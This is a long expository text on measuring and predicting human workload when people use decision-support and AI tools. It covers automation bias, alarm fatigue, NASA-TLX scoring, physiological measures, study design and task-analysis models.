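An operator can react faster and feel less workload without controlling a plant any better. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three sets of faults. All of them had on-screen procedures. About half also had a panel that showed the likely cause and the relevant steps, and sometimes recommended an exact control setting.

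People with the panel rated their workload lower, reacted sooner and faced fewer alarms. But they recovered the plant about as often as people without it and did worse on a measure of overall performance. That measure is hard to interpret, because the paper first defines it by recovery time, which was shorter with the panel, and later by how correctly people stabilised the plant. When many alarms came at once, people found it hard to recover the plant and to follow the recommended settings precisely.

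People also tended to rate the advice as extra work, but their overall workload ratings were lower. Both ratings could be right if the panel removed more searching than it added in reading. Situation awareness scores were lower with the panel, although the paper's summary says that awareness rose. If the scores are right, some of the work the panel removed had been keeping people aware of the situation.

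A tool's benefit can also shrink as the task gets harder. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial managers three decisions to make from the same factory data. Half used a dashboard of charts and filters, and half used a language-model chatbot.

| Task | Accuracy with chat | Accuracy with dashboard | Extra workload with dashboard (model's scale) |
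|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93.3% | 85.7% | 1.74 |
| Middle | 86.6% | 82.7% | 0.91 |
| Hardest | 47.0% | 50.2% | 0.78 |

The chatbot lowered workload on every task compared with the dashboard, but the reduction on the hardest task was less than half the reduction on the easiest. It was faster only on the less demanding tasks, and accuracy did not differ significantly overall. The researchers' explanation, which fits the checking condition, is that a chatbot saves people from hunting through charts but doesn't keep the evidence in view as a dashboard does. On a hard question, people therefore have to remember earlier answers, compare them and verify claims whose basis they can't see.

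Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so fatigue or practice may explain part of the change. Managers were no more willing to base a decision solely on the chatbot than on the dashboard, which suggests that many expected to check its answers. A sensible design would let people ask a question in words and then show them the chart behind the answer.

### Whether explanations raise workload

An explanation gives people more to read but can spare them from guessing why the software did something. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) examines which effect is larger by reviewing 17 experiments on "transparency", meaning displays that show what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. More than half of the experiments concerned military work.

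The review found a general trend towards better situation awareness and performance with more transparency, without added workload, both when people responded to the software's proposals (roughly, in the loop) and when they supervised it (roughly, on the loop). It did not draw the same conclusion for people who only monitored. The results also varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the main display. An earlier review had found one study in which wider pupils suggested added workload, and had found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance.

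In Hossain and colleagues' experiment on approval prompts, reviewers with a full log reported much more workload than those with a short description. This seems to conflict with findings of no effect, but the reviewers had to search the log for what mattered, while many transparency displays add a few facts to a screen the operator is already watching. Small experiments can also miss a modest increase in workload, so finding no effect doesn't prove that explanations add no work. Together, these results suggest that people can absorb short explanations placed where they are already looking, and that long ones take effort.

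Explanations can also lead people to accept recommendations they should be checking. Figliè and colleagues cite studies in which people over-relied on AI more when explanations were more elaborate or tasks were harder. A designer should therefore test an explanation with both right and wrong recommendations. If people accept both more often with the explanation than without it, the explanation has increased their trust without helping them check.

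### Automation bias

People who rely on a tool can overlook problems it fails to point out and follow its wrong advice, which psychologists call *automation bias*. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with the help of a computerised aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid wrongly told students to act, they did so about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

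Limited attention explains much of this. If a tool is right 95 times out of 100, checking it is wasted effort 95 times, so someone with other work has good reason to spend that effort elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that people monitor automation less carefully mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. The review found the problem in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

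Expertise seems to help in some settings. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, all groups were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. Even the most experienced lost nearly half their accuracy, although they could see all the evidence themselves.

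Time pressure makes it harder to check a tool's advice, but it does not necessarily make people accept wrong advice more often. Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice and time pressure. The advice improved accuracy overall, but wrong advice also led the specialists to abandon correct first estimates at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it appeared to make them more serious. In a 2024 experiment with logic puzzles, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI help best balanced speed and accuracy, and that people prone to over-reliance used the help differently from others. A tool that works well in an unhurried trial may therefore do worse in an emergency.

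### Alarm fatigue

Alarms are the simplest decision-support tools, and people often trust them too little. *Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to ignore, silence or respond slowly to alarms after too many unhelpful ones. It resembles the approval fatigue of people who supervise AI agents, except that the easiest response to an alarm is to dismiss it.

The best-known figures on this added work come from hospitals. In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded the monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. They examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of software alerts about drug interactions and doses. Many of those overrides were probably right, because the alert did not matter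 for that patient, so a high override rate is better evidence of wasted reading than of wrong decisions.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose software checks the tank 100,000 times and a dangerous rise is under way during 100 of those checks. It detects 99% of the dangerous rises and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. That gives 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9% of alarms are real. If each alarm takes a minute to check, the operator spends more than 18 hours finding the 99 real ones. A designer may make the detector more sensitive to avoid missing faults, but this usually adds false alarms, which can lead the operator to miss a real fault.

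One way to limit the work that alerts add is to alert people only to what they haven't already seen. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 military students directed the protection of a simulated convoy using several large screens while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The display showed a message, changed a colour or flashed a box only if the student did not notice an important change within three seconds.

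Students performed significantly better with these cues, and 88% did not notice them. The researchers had chosen in advance which changes were important, so the software would not have helped with a fault they had not listed. An eye tracker can also detect only where someone looked, not whether they understood what they saw.

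## Measuring workload while people use a system

In a study by Adams and colleagues, commanders of a robot swarm rated their own workload at 33 on average, while software estimated it at about 47 from their heart rate, breathing and speech. To decide which number to act on, designers of the next version of the swarm need to know what each kind of measurement can detect.

Researchers measure workload in four ways. They score how well people do the job, ask them to rate how hard it was, give them a second task to do at the same time, or record signals from their bodies.

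### What a good measure needs

O'Donnell and Eggemeier, in *Workload Assessment Methodology*, a handbook chapter for engineers, compare these methods on several criteria:

- **Sensitivity:** whether the measure changes when workload changes.
- **Diagnosticity:** whether it shows which capacity is under strain, such as seeing, thinking or controlling something by hand.
- **Intrusiveness:** how much the act of measuring disturbs the job.
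- **Practicality:** how much equipment and training it takes. They also consider whether operators will accept the method, since an experienced pilot may ignore an extra task that seems artificial.

People compensate for higher workload by working harder, so their scores on the job itself stay level until they have no capacity left. When workload is extreme, performance is so poor that scores can't be used to tell one workload from another. O'Donnell and Eggemeier note that most practical questions concern the range of workloads where scores stay level.

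| Method | Detects load before performance drops | Shows where the load is | Disturbs the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on the job | No | Rarely | No |
| People's own ratings | Yes | Rarely | Little, if people rate afterwards |
| A second task | Yes | Often | Often |
| Body signals | Yes | Sometimes | Usually little |

They also point out that nobody can answer "Is workload too high?" without first defining "too high." A usable question is whether the valve operator could still diagnose a second overheating tank within ten minutes while handling the ordinary flow of requests.

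### NASA-TLX and a worked example

The most widely used rating method is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, built it from 16 experiments that ranged from simple laboratory tasks to flight simulation. They define workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance. After a task, the person rates six things from 0 to 100:

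- **mental demand**, such as thinking, remembering and searching;
- **physical demand**;
- **temporal demand**, meaning time pressure;
- **performance**, from good (0) to poor (100);
- **effort**;
- **frustration**.

On the performance scale, a high number means that the person thinks they did badly, which is the opposite of what many people expect. For this reason, Hart and Staveland considered reading the questions aloud the least desirable method, although it was the easiest.

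The person then looks at each of the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one that contributed more to the workload of that task. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. The overall score is

weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

Suppose the valve operator fills in the questionnaire after an hour of pressure alarms.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
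|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 340 | 15 | 1,100 |

The weighted score is 1,100 / 15 = 73.3. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and take a simple average, known as Raw TLX, which here is 340 / 6 = 56.7. More than half of the gap comes from physical demand, which has a weight of one sixth in the simple average and zero in the weighted score.

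The gap isn't always so large, but *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) also warns that the simple and weighted averages can differ greatly in specific cases. Neither is clearly better. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, including 29 that compared the two, and found the simple average sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes the same. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, argue that the weighting is arbitrary because the most important scale can never count for more than a third (5/15) of the score and the least important usually drops out.

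For desk work, the simple average has its own drawback. If a tool lowers mental demand by 12 points and changes nothing else, the average falls by only 2. Researchers should therefore choose one version before the study and also report the six ratings separately. Hertzum (2022), in *Associations among workload dimensions, performance, and situational characteristics*, reviewed 384 papers and found that the six scales are related but somewhat independent, so the separate ratings can help a designer see what to fix.

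In Hart and Staveland's tests, people needed less than a minute for the questionnaire's ratings and up to two minutes for the pairs. NASA lets anyone use or adapt the questionnaire without permission. When the same people rated the same tasks four weeks later, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of .83. But ratings on a computer averaged 7 points higher than ratings on paper, so a team that switches format halfway through a study could mistake the switch for an effect of its tool.

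### What a score means

Scores from other jobs can help interpret the operator's 56.7. Hertzum's *How Demanding Is Healthcare Work?* collected simple averages from 37 studies of clinicians in real workplaces. The median was 47, the 70th percentile was 57, the 80th was 70 and the 90th was 74, so 56.7 would be higher than the scores in about 70% of those studies. The weighted 73.3 can't be ranked this way because Hertzum left out weighted scores.

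These percentiles describe study averages. Individual scores vary more than averages do, so a score of 57 is less unusual for one operator than as the average of a group. The comparison also depends on the job. Nurses averaged 63 and physicians 40, so 56.7 is below the average for nurses and well above the average for physicians.

Workload scores vary as widely in other fields. Babaei and colleagues describe Rebecca Grier's review of 1,173 scores, which ranged from about 6 to 88.5. In two of its samples, people only had to wait, and they still scored 12.0 and 14.8.

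A high percentile shows that people find a job harder than most jobs, not that they are overloaded. Some researchers label score ranges, but the labels conflict. *Factors influencing fatigue, mental workload and burnout among Chinese health care workers* counts 41 to 60 as moderate, and *User Experience Evaluation of a Spinal Surgery Robot* counts 50 to 79 as high, so a score of 56.7 is moderate in one paper and high in the other. *Construction and evaluation of a predictive model for high mental workload risk* sets its limit for nurses at 65 because that was about the average in earlier research. A limit at the average puts roughly half of all nurses in the "high" group, whether or not their workload affects their work.

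Even the same task can produce very different workload scores. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* compares 19 studies that used the NASA multitasking program from Rowan's experiments. Easy versions averaged 25.3 and ranged from 10 to 56, while hard versions averaged 62.8 and ranged from 45 to 77, so a score of 50 could have come from either. People judge a task against what they have just done, and they spread their answers to fit the range of tasks in the study.

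Equal differences in score may not reflect equal differences in workload, either. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so a score of 80 does not mean 33% more workload than a score of 60.

For these reasons Hart thought researchers were still a long way from a "redline", a score that marks overload in every job. A designer can still look for a redline for a specific job. If simulated emergencies get steadily harder and operators begin missing the deadline when they rate their workload at around 65, then 65 is a useful warning level for that job, that group of operators and that version of the questionnaire.

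### Adding a second task

Researchers can measure an operator's spare attention by adding a simple second task, which the operator does only as the main job allows. Most commonly, a light or tone comes on every few seconds and the operator presses a button. Suppose the valve operator takes 350 milliseconds to respond with nothing else to do, 450 while supervising and 700 while diagnosing a fault. The operator has less spare capacity during the diagnosis, even if they supervise and diagnose perfectly. Some of the driving studies in Vasta and Biondi's review measured workload in this way.

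A 1968 experiment by McDonnell, which O'Donnell and Eggemeier describe, came closer to measuring the fraction of capacity in use. People in a flight simulator controlled the aircraft's pitch as their main job. Meanwhile they kept its roll steady, and the roll grew more and more unstable until their control of pitch slipped. The level of instability they could handle gives two formulas:

spare capacity = level reached while flying / level reached with the second task alone

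workload = 1 − spare capacity

Someone who manages a level of 5 alone but only 2 while flying has 2/5 = 40% of their capacity to spare, and a workload of 60%. Pilots' ratings of how hard the aircraft was to handle closely tracked this workload figure. The calculation resembles the ratio *D*/*C*, but covers only the kind of capacity that both tasks use, which here was mostly for steering.

That limit can help an engineer work out which capacity is short by trying several second tasks, some that require looking and some that require listening. An engineer who uses only the wrong task can miss an overload. Asking an operator to repeat spoken numbers, for example, may reveal little about how hard they are searching a screen.

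The bigger problem is that the extra task can interfere with the main job. Some people neglect the job to do well on the extra task, so researchers need to check that job performance is the same with and without it. O'Donnell and Eggemeier suggest using a task that is already part of the work, such as a pilot's radio calls. In the control room, a colleague could phone to ask for the level in another tank, and the researcher could time the reply. If the operator is handling an emergency, even this is safe only in a simulator.

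### Signals from the body

Sensors avoid the interference because the operator doesn't have to respond to anything. Idesis and colleagues write that sensors, unlike questionnaires, record continuously and do not disturb the mental state researchers want to measure. Three signals are especially common.

**Pupil size.** In 1966 Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty showed that people's pupils grew with each digit they memorised and shrank as they repeated the digits back. The effect is usually less than half a millimetre, while a change in light can alter the pupil by several millimetres, so switching from a dark display to a bright one can hide it.

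**Heart-rate variability** is the slight variation in the time between heartbeats. It tends to decrease during mental effort. Talking, movement, stress and changes in breathing also affect it.

**Electroencephalography (EEG)** records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and software measures the strength of that activity at different frequencies. As workload rises, theta activity (4 to 8 cycles a second) usually increases and alpha activity (8 to 12) decreases. Researchers typically analyse 30 seconds at a time, though windows of 3 seconds are possible. Theta activity also increases with drowsiness, so a rise could mean the operator is overloaded or falling asleep.

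Fallahi, Motamedzade and colleagues (2016) measured several of these signals in 40 operators in working control rooms for cement, power and city traffic (*Assessment of operators' mental workload using physiological and subjective measures*). They recorded each person for five minutes at a time at rest, during a quiet period, during a busy period, and at rest again at the end of the shift.

| | Rest | Quiet period | Busy period | Rest after the shift |
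|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, weighted | – | 52.1 | 63.4 | – |
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | 75.9 | 77.8 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| Heart-rate variability (ms) | 91.8 | 94.6 | 87.3 | 109.0 |
| Theta activity (μV) | 13.1 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 10.4 |
| Alpha activity (μV) | 10.8 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 10.3 |

The EEG followed the expected pattern, but neither of the two standard measures of heart-rate variability changed significantly (the table shows one of them). Heart rate rose by only two beats a minute from the quiet period to the busy one, and it was highest when the operators were resting after work. A monitor that relied on heart rate would have identified the resting operators as the busiest. The researchers also asked people to move as little as possible and not to talk to colleagues, which few control rooms could require on an ordinary shift.

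### How accurate the sensors are

Sensors look most accurate when their software is trained and tested on the same person in the same setting. In a 2008 experiment, David Grimes and colleagues used EEG to distinguish two levels of memory load with up to 99% accuracy, and four levels with up to 88%.

Workload estimates become less accurate when the same person comes back on another day. In a competition that Raphaëlle Roy and colleagues reported in 2022, 15 volunteers used the NASA multitasking program at three levels of difficulty, in three sessions a week apart. Eleven teams of researchers built software to recognise the level in a session it had not been trained on. Guessing would be right a third of the time. No team reached 60% accuracy, and four did no better than chance.

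New people add another source of error, because brain signals and heart rhythms differ between people. Some other measurements may work better on new people. In 2018 Lex Fridman and colleagues used video of 92 drivers on real roads to distinguish three levels of mental load with 86% accuracy, without calibrating the software to each driver. However, all three levels came from one memory exercise, so the software may have learned how people look while doing that exercise and might not recognise a driver struggling with a confusing junction.

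The situation had not changed much by 2026. Idesis and colleagues expect sensors to become practical in places such as cars, but stress that the results depend on how realistic the recordings are. They say workplace research is still at an early stage for one newer method, which uses infrared light to track blood oxygen in the brain. An organisation considering a workload monitor should ask how accurate it was on people, days and jobs that were not used to develop it, because an accuracy figure from the same people in the same session could be far too optimistic.

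### Why the measures disagree

Extra effort is the most common reason that performance holds steady as workload rises. In a study by Fallahi and colleagues, operators' ratings of mental demand rose from 54 in a quiet period to 73 in a busy one, and their ratings of effort rose from 51 to 63, but their ratings of their own performance barely changed. A manager who looked only at results would think the two periods were equally easy.

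The measures also cover different stretches of time. Suppose an operator spends 50 minutes of an hour at a workload of 30 and 10 minutes at 90. The average is (50 × 30 + 10 × 90) / 60 = 40, the same as for a colleague who stays at 40 throughout, but the peak is more than twice as high. Babaei and colleagues report that a single rating given afterwards seems to reflect the peak, the average and the total work in unknown proportions, whereas a sensor can show the 10 difficult minutes separately.

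Ratings can also reflect the wrong feature of a task. O'Donnell and Eggemeier cite research by Wickens and Yei-Yu Yeh in which ratings depended heavily on how many things people were doing at once and less on how difficult each one was. A tool that combines two displays into one might therefore lower workload ratings without making the diagnosis easier. People may also rate a task as harder because they know they did badly, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean that workload caused the poor performance.

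Workload ratings also fall when people's minds wander, as happened with the drone supervisors Gouraud and colleagues studied. If a new tool lowers ratings but operators respond more slowly to a probe, they may have stopped paying attention.

These disagreements have led researchers to dispute what workload is. If it is a single real quantity, good measures of it should rise and fall together, but often they don't. In a 2015 study, Gerald Matthews and colleagues gave 150 people simulated military monitoring tasks and found that many measures responded to task difficulty but had little relation to one another. In 2025, Babaei and colleagues found little agreement even between two questionnaires. They describe an alternative view, in which "workload" is only a label for whatever a particular scale records, and scores from different scales are not interchangeable.

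A designer needs to choose the main measure before the test, but can do so without settling that dispute. A team that chooses among five measures afterwards can usually find one that favours its tool.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a tool is wrong in one case out of 50, and workload is 40 when it is right and 90 when it is wrong. The average is (49 × 40 + 90) / 50 = 41. Without errors it would be 40, a difference too small for a questionnaire to detect.

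### A pilot study without the tool

In a September 2026 study, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch built an offline AI assistant that finds relevant passages in military manuals, and worked with four image analysts from the Brazilian Air Force. The analysts wrote a report identifying electronic equipment in a reconnaissance image, using only the manual and their usual software, and then completed an unweighted NASA-TLX with scales from 1 to 7. Mental demand averaged 6.0, effort 5.0 and the overall score 4.2. There were no other workload scores to compare these with, which limits what they can show.

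Dantas and colleagues write that the results strongly support the case for such a tool, which is "positioned to directly reduce mental demand and effort", but the analysts never used the assistant. The ratings suggest that there is work to remove, but a tool also adds reading, checking and correcting, and nobody measured how much.

The researchers also compared people with the software on a different task, a ten-question test about the manual. Four analysts took an average of 26.5 minutes; three got every question right and one got eight. The software got eight right in 7.1 minutes when it gave only its answers. The researchers consider justifications essential for checking its work, and when it had to include them it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst, who also got eight right.

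Four people are too few to estimate even the manual task's workload precisely. The researchers note that the average rating of 4.2 is above the middle of the scale, but with a standard deviation of 1.1, the true average for such analysts could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 6.0.

Dantas and colleagues call the study a pilot and plan to repeat the report-writing task with the same analysts using the assistant. That would provide the missing comparison, but everyone would use the assistant second, so any improvement could be due to practice. Also, even if the assistant made no difference, all four analysts would rate it as easier than the manual method about one time in 16 by chance.

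### What a sound test looks like

To test whether the valve software's diagnoses reduce workload, engineers should have each operator work both with and without the software, on different faults of similar difficulty. Half the operators should start with the software and half without it, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally. The engineers should record decision quality and time as well as workload.

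Before the test, operators should practise with the software until their results stop improving. Hart and Staveland found that frustration became a less important source of workload as people's performance improved with training, so a test on beginners partly measures unfamiliarity. The practice should include some wrong diagnoses by the software, since operators in a real plant will eventually learn that it makes mistakes.

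If the software is wrong in 2% of real cases, it should be wrong in about 2% of test cases. Making it wrong in 20% would produce more data in less time, but would also teach people to check everything. At 2%, an operator who works through 50 cases sees one error. Engineers can put that error at a different point for each person and analyse the case with the error separately from the other 49. However, each person then provides only one failure, and proving that people catch such failures dependably takes many more trials than detecting a change in average workload.

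To capture peak as well as average workload, operators should give a rating immediately after the hardest episode and another at the end. The six NASA-TLX ratings, without the pairwise comparisons, are quick enough to do twice. In *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance*, a simulated-flight experiment, participants completed the ratings and all 15 comparisons after every 20-minute phase in about 30 seconds, or less than 1.5 seconds per answer. A reaction-time probe can measure workload between ratings, as can an eye tracker if screen brightness stays constant.

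**Enough participants.** When everyone works in both conditions, a common approximation for the number of people is

*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

Here *d* is the smallest change in score worth detecting, and *s* is the standard deviation of that change across people. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size *d* with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. To detect a 10-point drop when individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the engineers need (2.8 × 20 / 10)² = 31.4, or about 32 operators, which a small correction raises to 34. The AI agents that *Synthetic TLX* (2026) uses to forecast workload scores can't replace any of these operators. With four operators and the same variation, the test could reliably detect only drops larger than 28 points.

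## Estimating workload before the software is built

A test with 34 operators can't be run until there is software for them to use, and by then mistakes are expensive to correct. Harris and Scott, in *Development and Proof of Concept of a Predictive Model of Flight Deck*, quote a rule of thumb that a problem costing £1 to fix early in design costs £10 during detailed development and £100 once the system is in service. The figures are too neat to take literally, but the rising cost is why engineers try to estimate workload from a description of the job.

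### Listing the steps

That description is a *task analysis*, a list of everything the person has to do. The Department of Defense's *DoD Handbook* (1999) advises engineers to start with the mission, work out what functions it requires, assign each function to people, equipment or software, and break the functions assigned to people into tasks. *MIL-STD-46855A*, the standard that replaced it in 2011, requires more detail for critical tasks. Engineers must list the cue that starts the task, the information the person needs, the information the person has, the possible decisions, the actions that follow from each, the time available and the chance of recovering from an error.

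The standard also covers degraded conditions. For decision-support software, that means listing the steps people take when the software works, when it is wrong and when it is switched off.

*Human factors*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), recommends considering what people look at, listen to, think about and do by hand. Here is a short task analysis for the valve operator, whose screen now shows the probable cause of a pressure rise.

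| Step | Trigger | Time | Senses and responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | Chime | 2 s | Hearing |
| Read the diagnosis | Alert opens | 10 s | Sight, thinking |
| Check it against readings on other screens | Diagnosis read | 35 s | Sight, memory, thinking |
| Accept or reject it | Readings compared | 8 s | Thinking |
| Close the backup valve | Decision made | 5 s | Sight, hand |
| Confirm that the pressure is falling | Valve closed | 10 s | Sight |

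The total is 70 seconds, half of it spent looking at other screens. The designers could act on that before writing any code.

### Timeline analysis

A timeline analysis sets those times against the time the situation allows. For each interval,

load = time required / time available × 100%

In *Use of Task Timeline Analysis to Assess Crew Workload*, Stone, Gulick and Gabriel describe how Douglas Aircraft used this ratio from 1975 to judge how many crew an aircraft needed. Crew size mattered because an extra flight-crew member could add 4 to 5% to an airliner's direct operating costs. Engineers divided a flight into segments that began and ended at fixed events, such as reaching 1,000 feet. They listed every action in each segment, down to moving a hand to a switch. They took the time for each action from published equipment data, a formula based on reaching distance, stopwatch timings of speech,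 trials in a mock-up and video from earlier flights.

Suppose the valve operator has 20 seconds of routine work in every minute. In the seventh minute of a ten-minute period, an alert arrives that requires 70 seconds of work within 60 seconds.

| Interval | Time required | Time available | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten minutes | 270 s | 600 s | 45% |
| Minutes 7 and 8 | 110 s | 120 s | 92% |
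| Minute 7 | 90 s | 60 s | 150% |

Averaged over the ten minutes, the operator has plenty of time, but the work in the seventh minute cannot be done in a minute. An engineer who reports only the average will miss this. The alert alone takes 70 seconds, or 117% of the time available, even if the operator drops all the routine work. Putting the relevant readings beside the diagnosis might cut the check from 35 seconds to 15. The alert would then take 50 seconds, or 83% of the minute, and would fit if the routine work can wait.

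The choice of interval therefore matters as much as the step times. In one Douglas example, the segments lasted from 10 seconds (before take-off) to more than 20 minutes (in cruise), and a very busy minute could go unnoticed in a segment that long.

The Douglas program added up steps as if the crew did them one at a time, which overstates the load on a pilot who can listen while setting a switch. It also calculated separate loads for speech and hearing, looking inside the cockpit, the left hand, the right hand and the feet, but not for thinking. An operator silently weighing a diagnosis would look idle, so a method that works well for switches can badly underestimate the work of supervising decision-support software.

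### What the 75% and 100% limits rest on

The 1999 handbook treats loads above 100% as unacceptable, 75% to 100% as undesirable, and below 75% as acceptable if the operator still has enough to do.

The 100% limit follows from arithmetic, as long as the person can do only one step at a time and the step times are right. The 75% limit is a judgement about how much slack people need, and neither the queue formula nor Lee and colleagues' experiments show a threshold there or at the 70% ceiling on utilisation.

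The step times may be the weakest part of the estimate. Chiles and Alluisi, in *On the Specification of Operator or Occupational Workload with Performance-Measurement Methods*, concluded that analytic methods seemed to give reasonable results but rested on "relatively fragile data bases". Two engineers who time the same job differently can put it on opposite sides of the 75% line. Douglas partly avoided this problem by mainly comparing designs with one another, because an error that affects both designs equally does not change their ranking.

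For workload analysis, the 2011 standard requires engineers to avoid both overloading and underloading people, and to estimate the visual, auditory, motor and cognitive parts of each task. The requirement gives no percentage.

### Scoring each sense separately

Army researchers developed the best-known way of scoring those parts in the 1980s, while planning a light helicopter called the LHX. Aldrich and Szabo describe it in *Predicting Operator Workload During System Design*. Analysts wrote a short description of what each task demanded in five *channels*: seeing, hearing, feeling (for instance, the position of a control), thinking and moving. They matched each description to the closest phrase on a scale from 1 to 7. At least two analysts scored every task independently and then agreed on a score.

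A computer placed the tasks on a timeline and, every half second, added up the scores in each channel for all the tasks under way. A total of 8 or more in any channel counted as an overload. If checking the readings scores 5 for seeing and watching a camera feed scores 4, doing both at once gives 9, which is an overload. Listening to a colleague while checking the readings adds nothing to the seeing score.

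Unlike a timeline, the scores show designers which channel is overloaded, and so whether a spoken message might work better than another window. But adding the scores is hard to justify because they began as ranks. The step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 6 to 7, and two tasks scoring 4 may not be harder together than one scoring 7.

Aldrich and Szabo planned to get evenly spaced values by asking other human factors specialists to compare the phrases in pairs. The revised thinking scale, published in 1989, also changed the order of some phrases. Recognising a signal rose from 2 on the original scale to 3.7, while choosing between alternatives fell from 3 to 1.2.

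Better spacing of the scale values doesn't fix the overload rule. The scale stops at 7, so no single task can cause an overload, however hard it is. Each channel also has its own total, so a pilot scoring 7 in all five at once would not count as overloaded.

The Army was already using the predictions to help decide whether the LHX needed one aviator or two, although Aldrich and Szabo acknowledged that nobody had yet validated them.

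### Comparing predictions with pilots' ratings

Harris and Scott's model tries to account for conflicts between channels. An expert scores each flying task on five activities, such as controlling the aircraft or checking data, and adds points for conditions such as turbulence. When two tasks overlap, the model multiplies their combined score by a figure between 1.1 and 2.0 that depends on how much they compete:

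predicted workload = (task 1 + task 2) × conflict + conditions

The researchers applied it to a Boeing 777 landing with no forward visibility and compared its predictions with pilots' ratings on the Bedford scale, a ten-point scale of spare capacity. The predictions and ratings rose and fell at roughly the same points in the landing. The predictions were about four times as large, but only because the units differed.

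This evidence is weak because the data came from three pilots, the researchers ran no statistical tests, and the pilots did not rate their workload during an actual landing. The researchers also averaged the predictions over ten steps at a time, which smooths out the short workload peaks that they consider unacceptable.

The formula also has a flaw, because adding a task can lower the predicted workload. Early predictions for single tasks were too low, so the researchers multiplied the task score by 1.5 in those cases. Steering the aircraft by hand scores 8, and with 3 points for conditions the model predicts 8 × 1.5 + 3 = 15. If the pilot also listens to an easy radio call, which scores 1 and has a conflict value of 1.2, the prediction falls to (8 + 1) × 1.2 + 3 = 13.8.

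Older models have had mixed results. In a 1986 test of CRAWL, a method that combines experts' channel scores with a timeline, predictions for six combat missions had an average correlation of .74 with the ratings of pilots who flew the missions in a simulator. A 2013 NASA review that Harris and Scott cite found lower average correlations with measured workload, from .21 to .61, so the predictions explained about 4% to 37% of the variation.

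Models predicted performance much better than they predicted how hard people found the work. In a 1992 comparison by Sarno and Wickens, several models explained between 61% and 77% of the variation in performance. Such a model is therefore more reliable for predicting where people will start dropping tasks than for predicting how hard the work will feel.

### Counting keystrokes

Once designers have drawn the screens, they can estimate how long each interaction takes. The *keystroke-level model*, which Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published in 1980, splits an interaction into small actions with standard times:

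- pressing a key, 0.28 seconds for an average typist;
- pointing with a mouse, 1.1 seconds;
- pressing or releasing a mouse button, 0.1 seconds;
- moving a hand between mouse and keyboard, 0.4 seconds;
- preparing mentally for the next action, 1.35 seconds.

Suppose the valve operator has to click on a box, type a setting such as "4.5" and press Enter. That takes 1.35 + 1.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + (4 × 0.28) = 4.17 seconds. A button that applies the recommended setting takes 1.35 + 1.1 + 0.2 = 2.65 seconds. The button saves about 30 seconds an hour if there are 20 alerts in that hour.

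That is little compared with the time the operator spends checking diagnoses. Savings on this scale matter more when people repeat an action hundreds of times a day. In a 1993 study, Wayne Gray, Bonnie John and Michael Atwood used a related method to predict that a telephone company's proposed workstation would add about 0.6 seconds to each call. The company expected the workstation to be faster, but a field trial confirmed that it was slower.

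Card and colleagues' predictions were typically off by about 21%. The model assumes a practised user who makes no mistakes and already knows what to do. The 1.35 seconds it allows for preparation covers remembering the next command, but not deciding whether a diagnosis is right.

### Simulating the job with random times

The methods so far give each step one duration, but the time people take varies. A *task-network simulation* links the steps in a diagram, draws a random duration for every step on each run, and can branch when something goes wrong. Thousands of runs show how often the whole job takes too long.

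Take the improved screen, on which an alert takes 50 seconds on average and the operator has 60. Suppose that the standard deviation of each step is half its average, and that the steps vary independently. The variances add up, so the standard deviation of the total is

0.5 × √(2² + 10² + 15² + 8² + 5² + 10²) = 11.4 seconds

If the totals roughly follow a bell curve, about 19% of alerts take more than 60 seconds, even though the timeline's 83% estimate for this screen seemed tight but possible. If operators who are slow at one step are slow at all of them, the standard deviation could reach 25 seconds, and about 34% of alerts would take more than 60 seconds.

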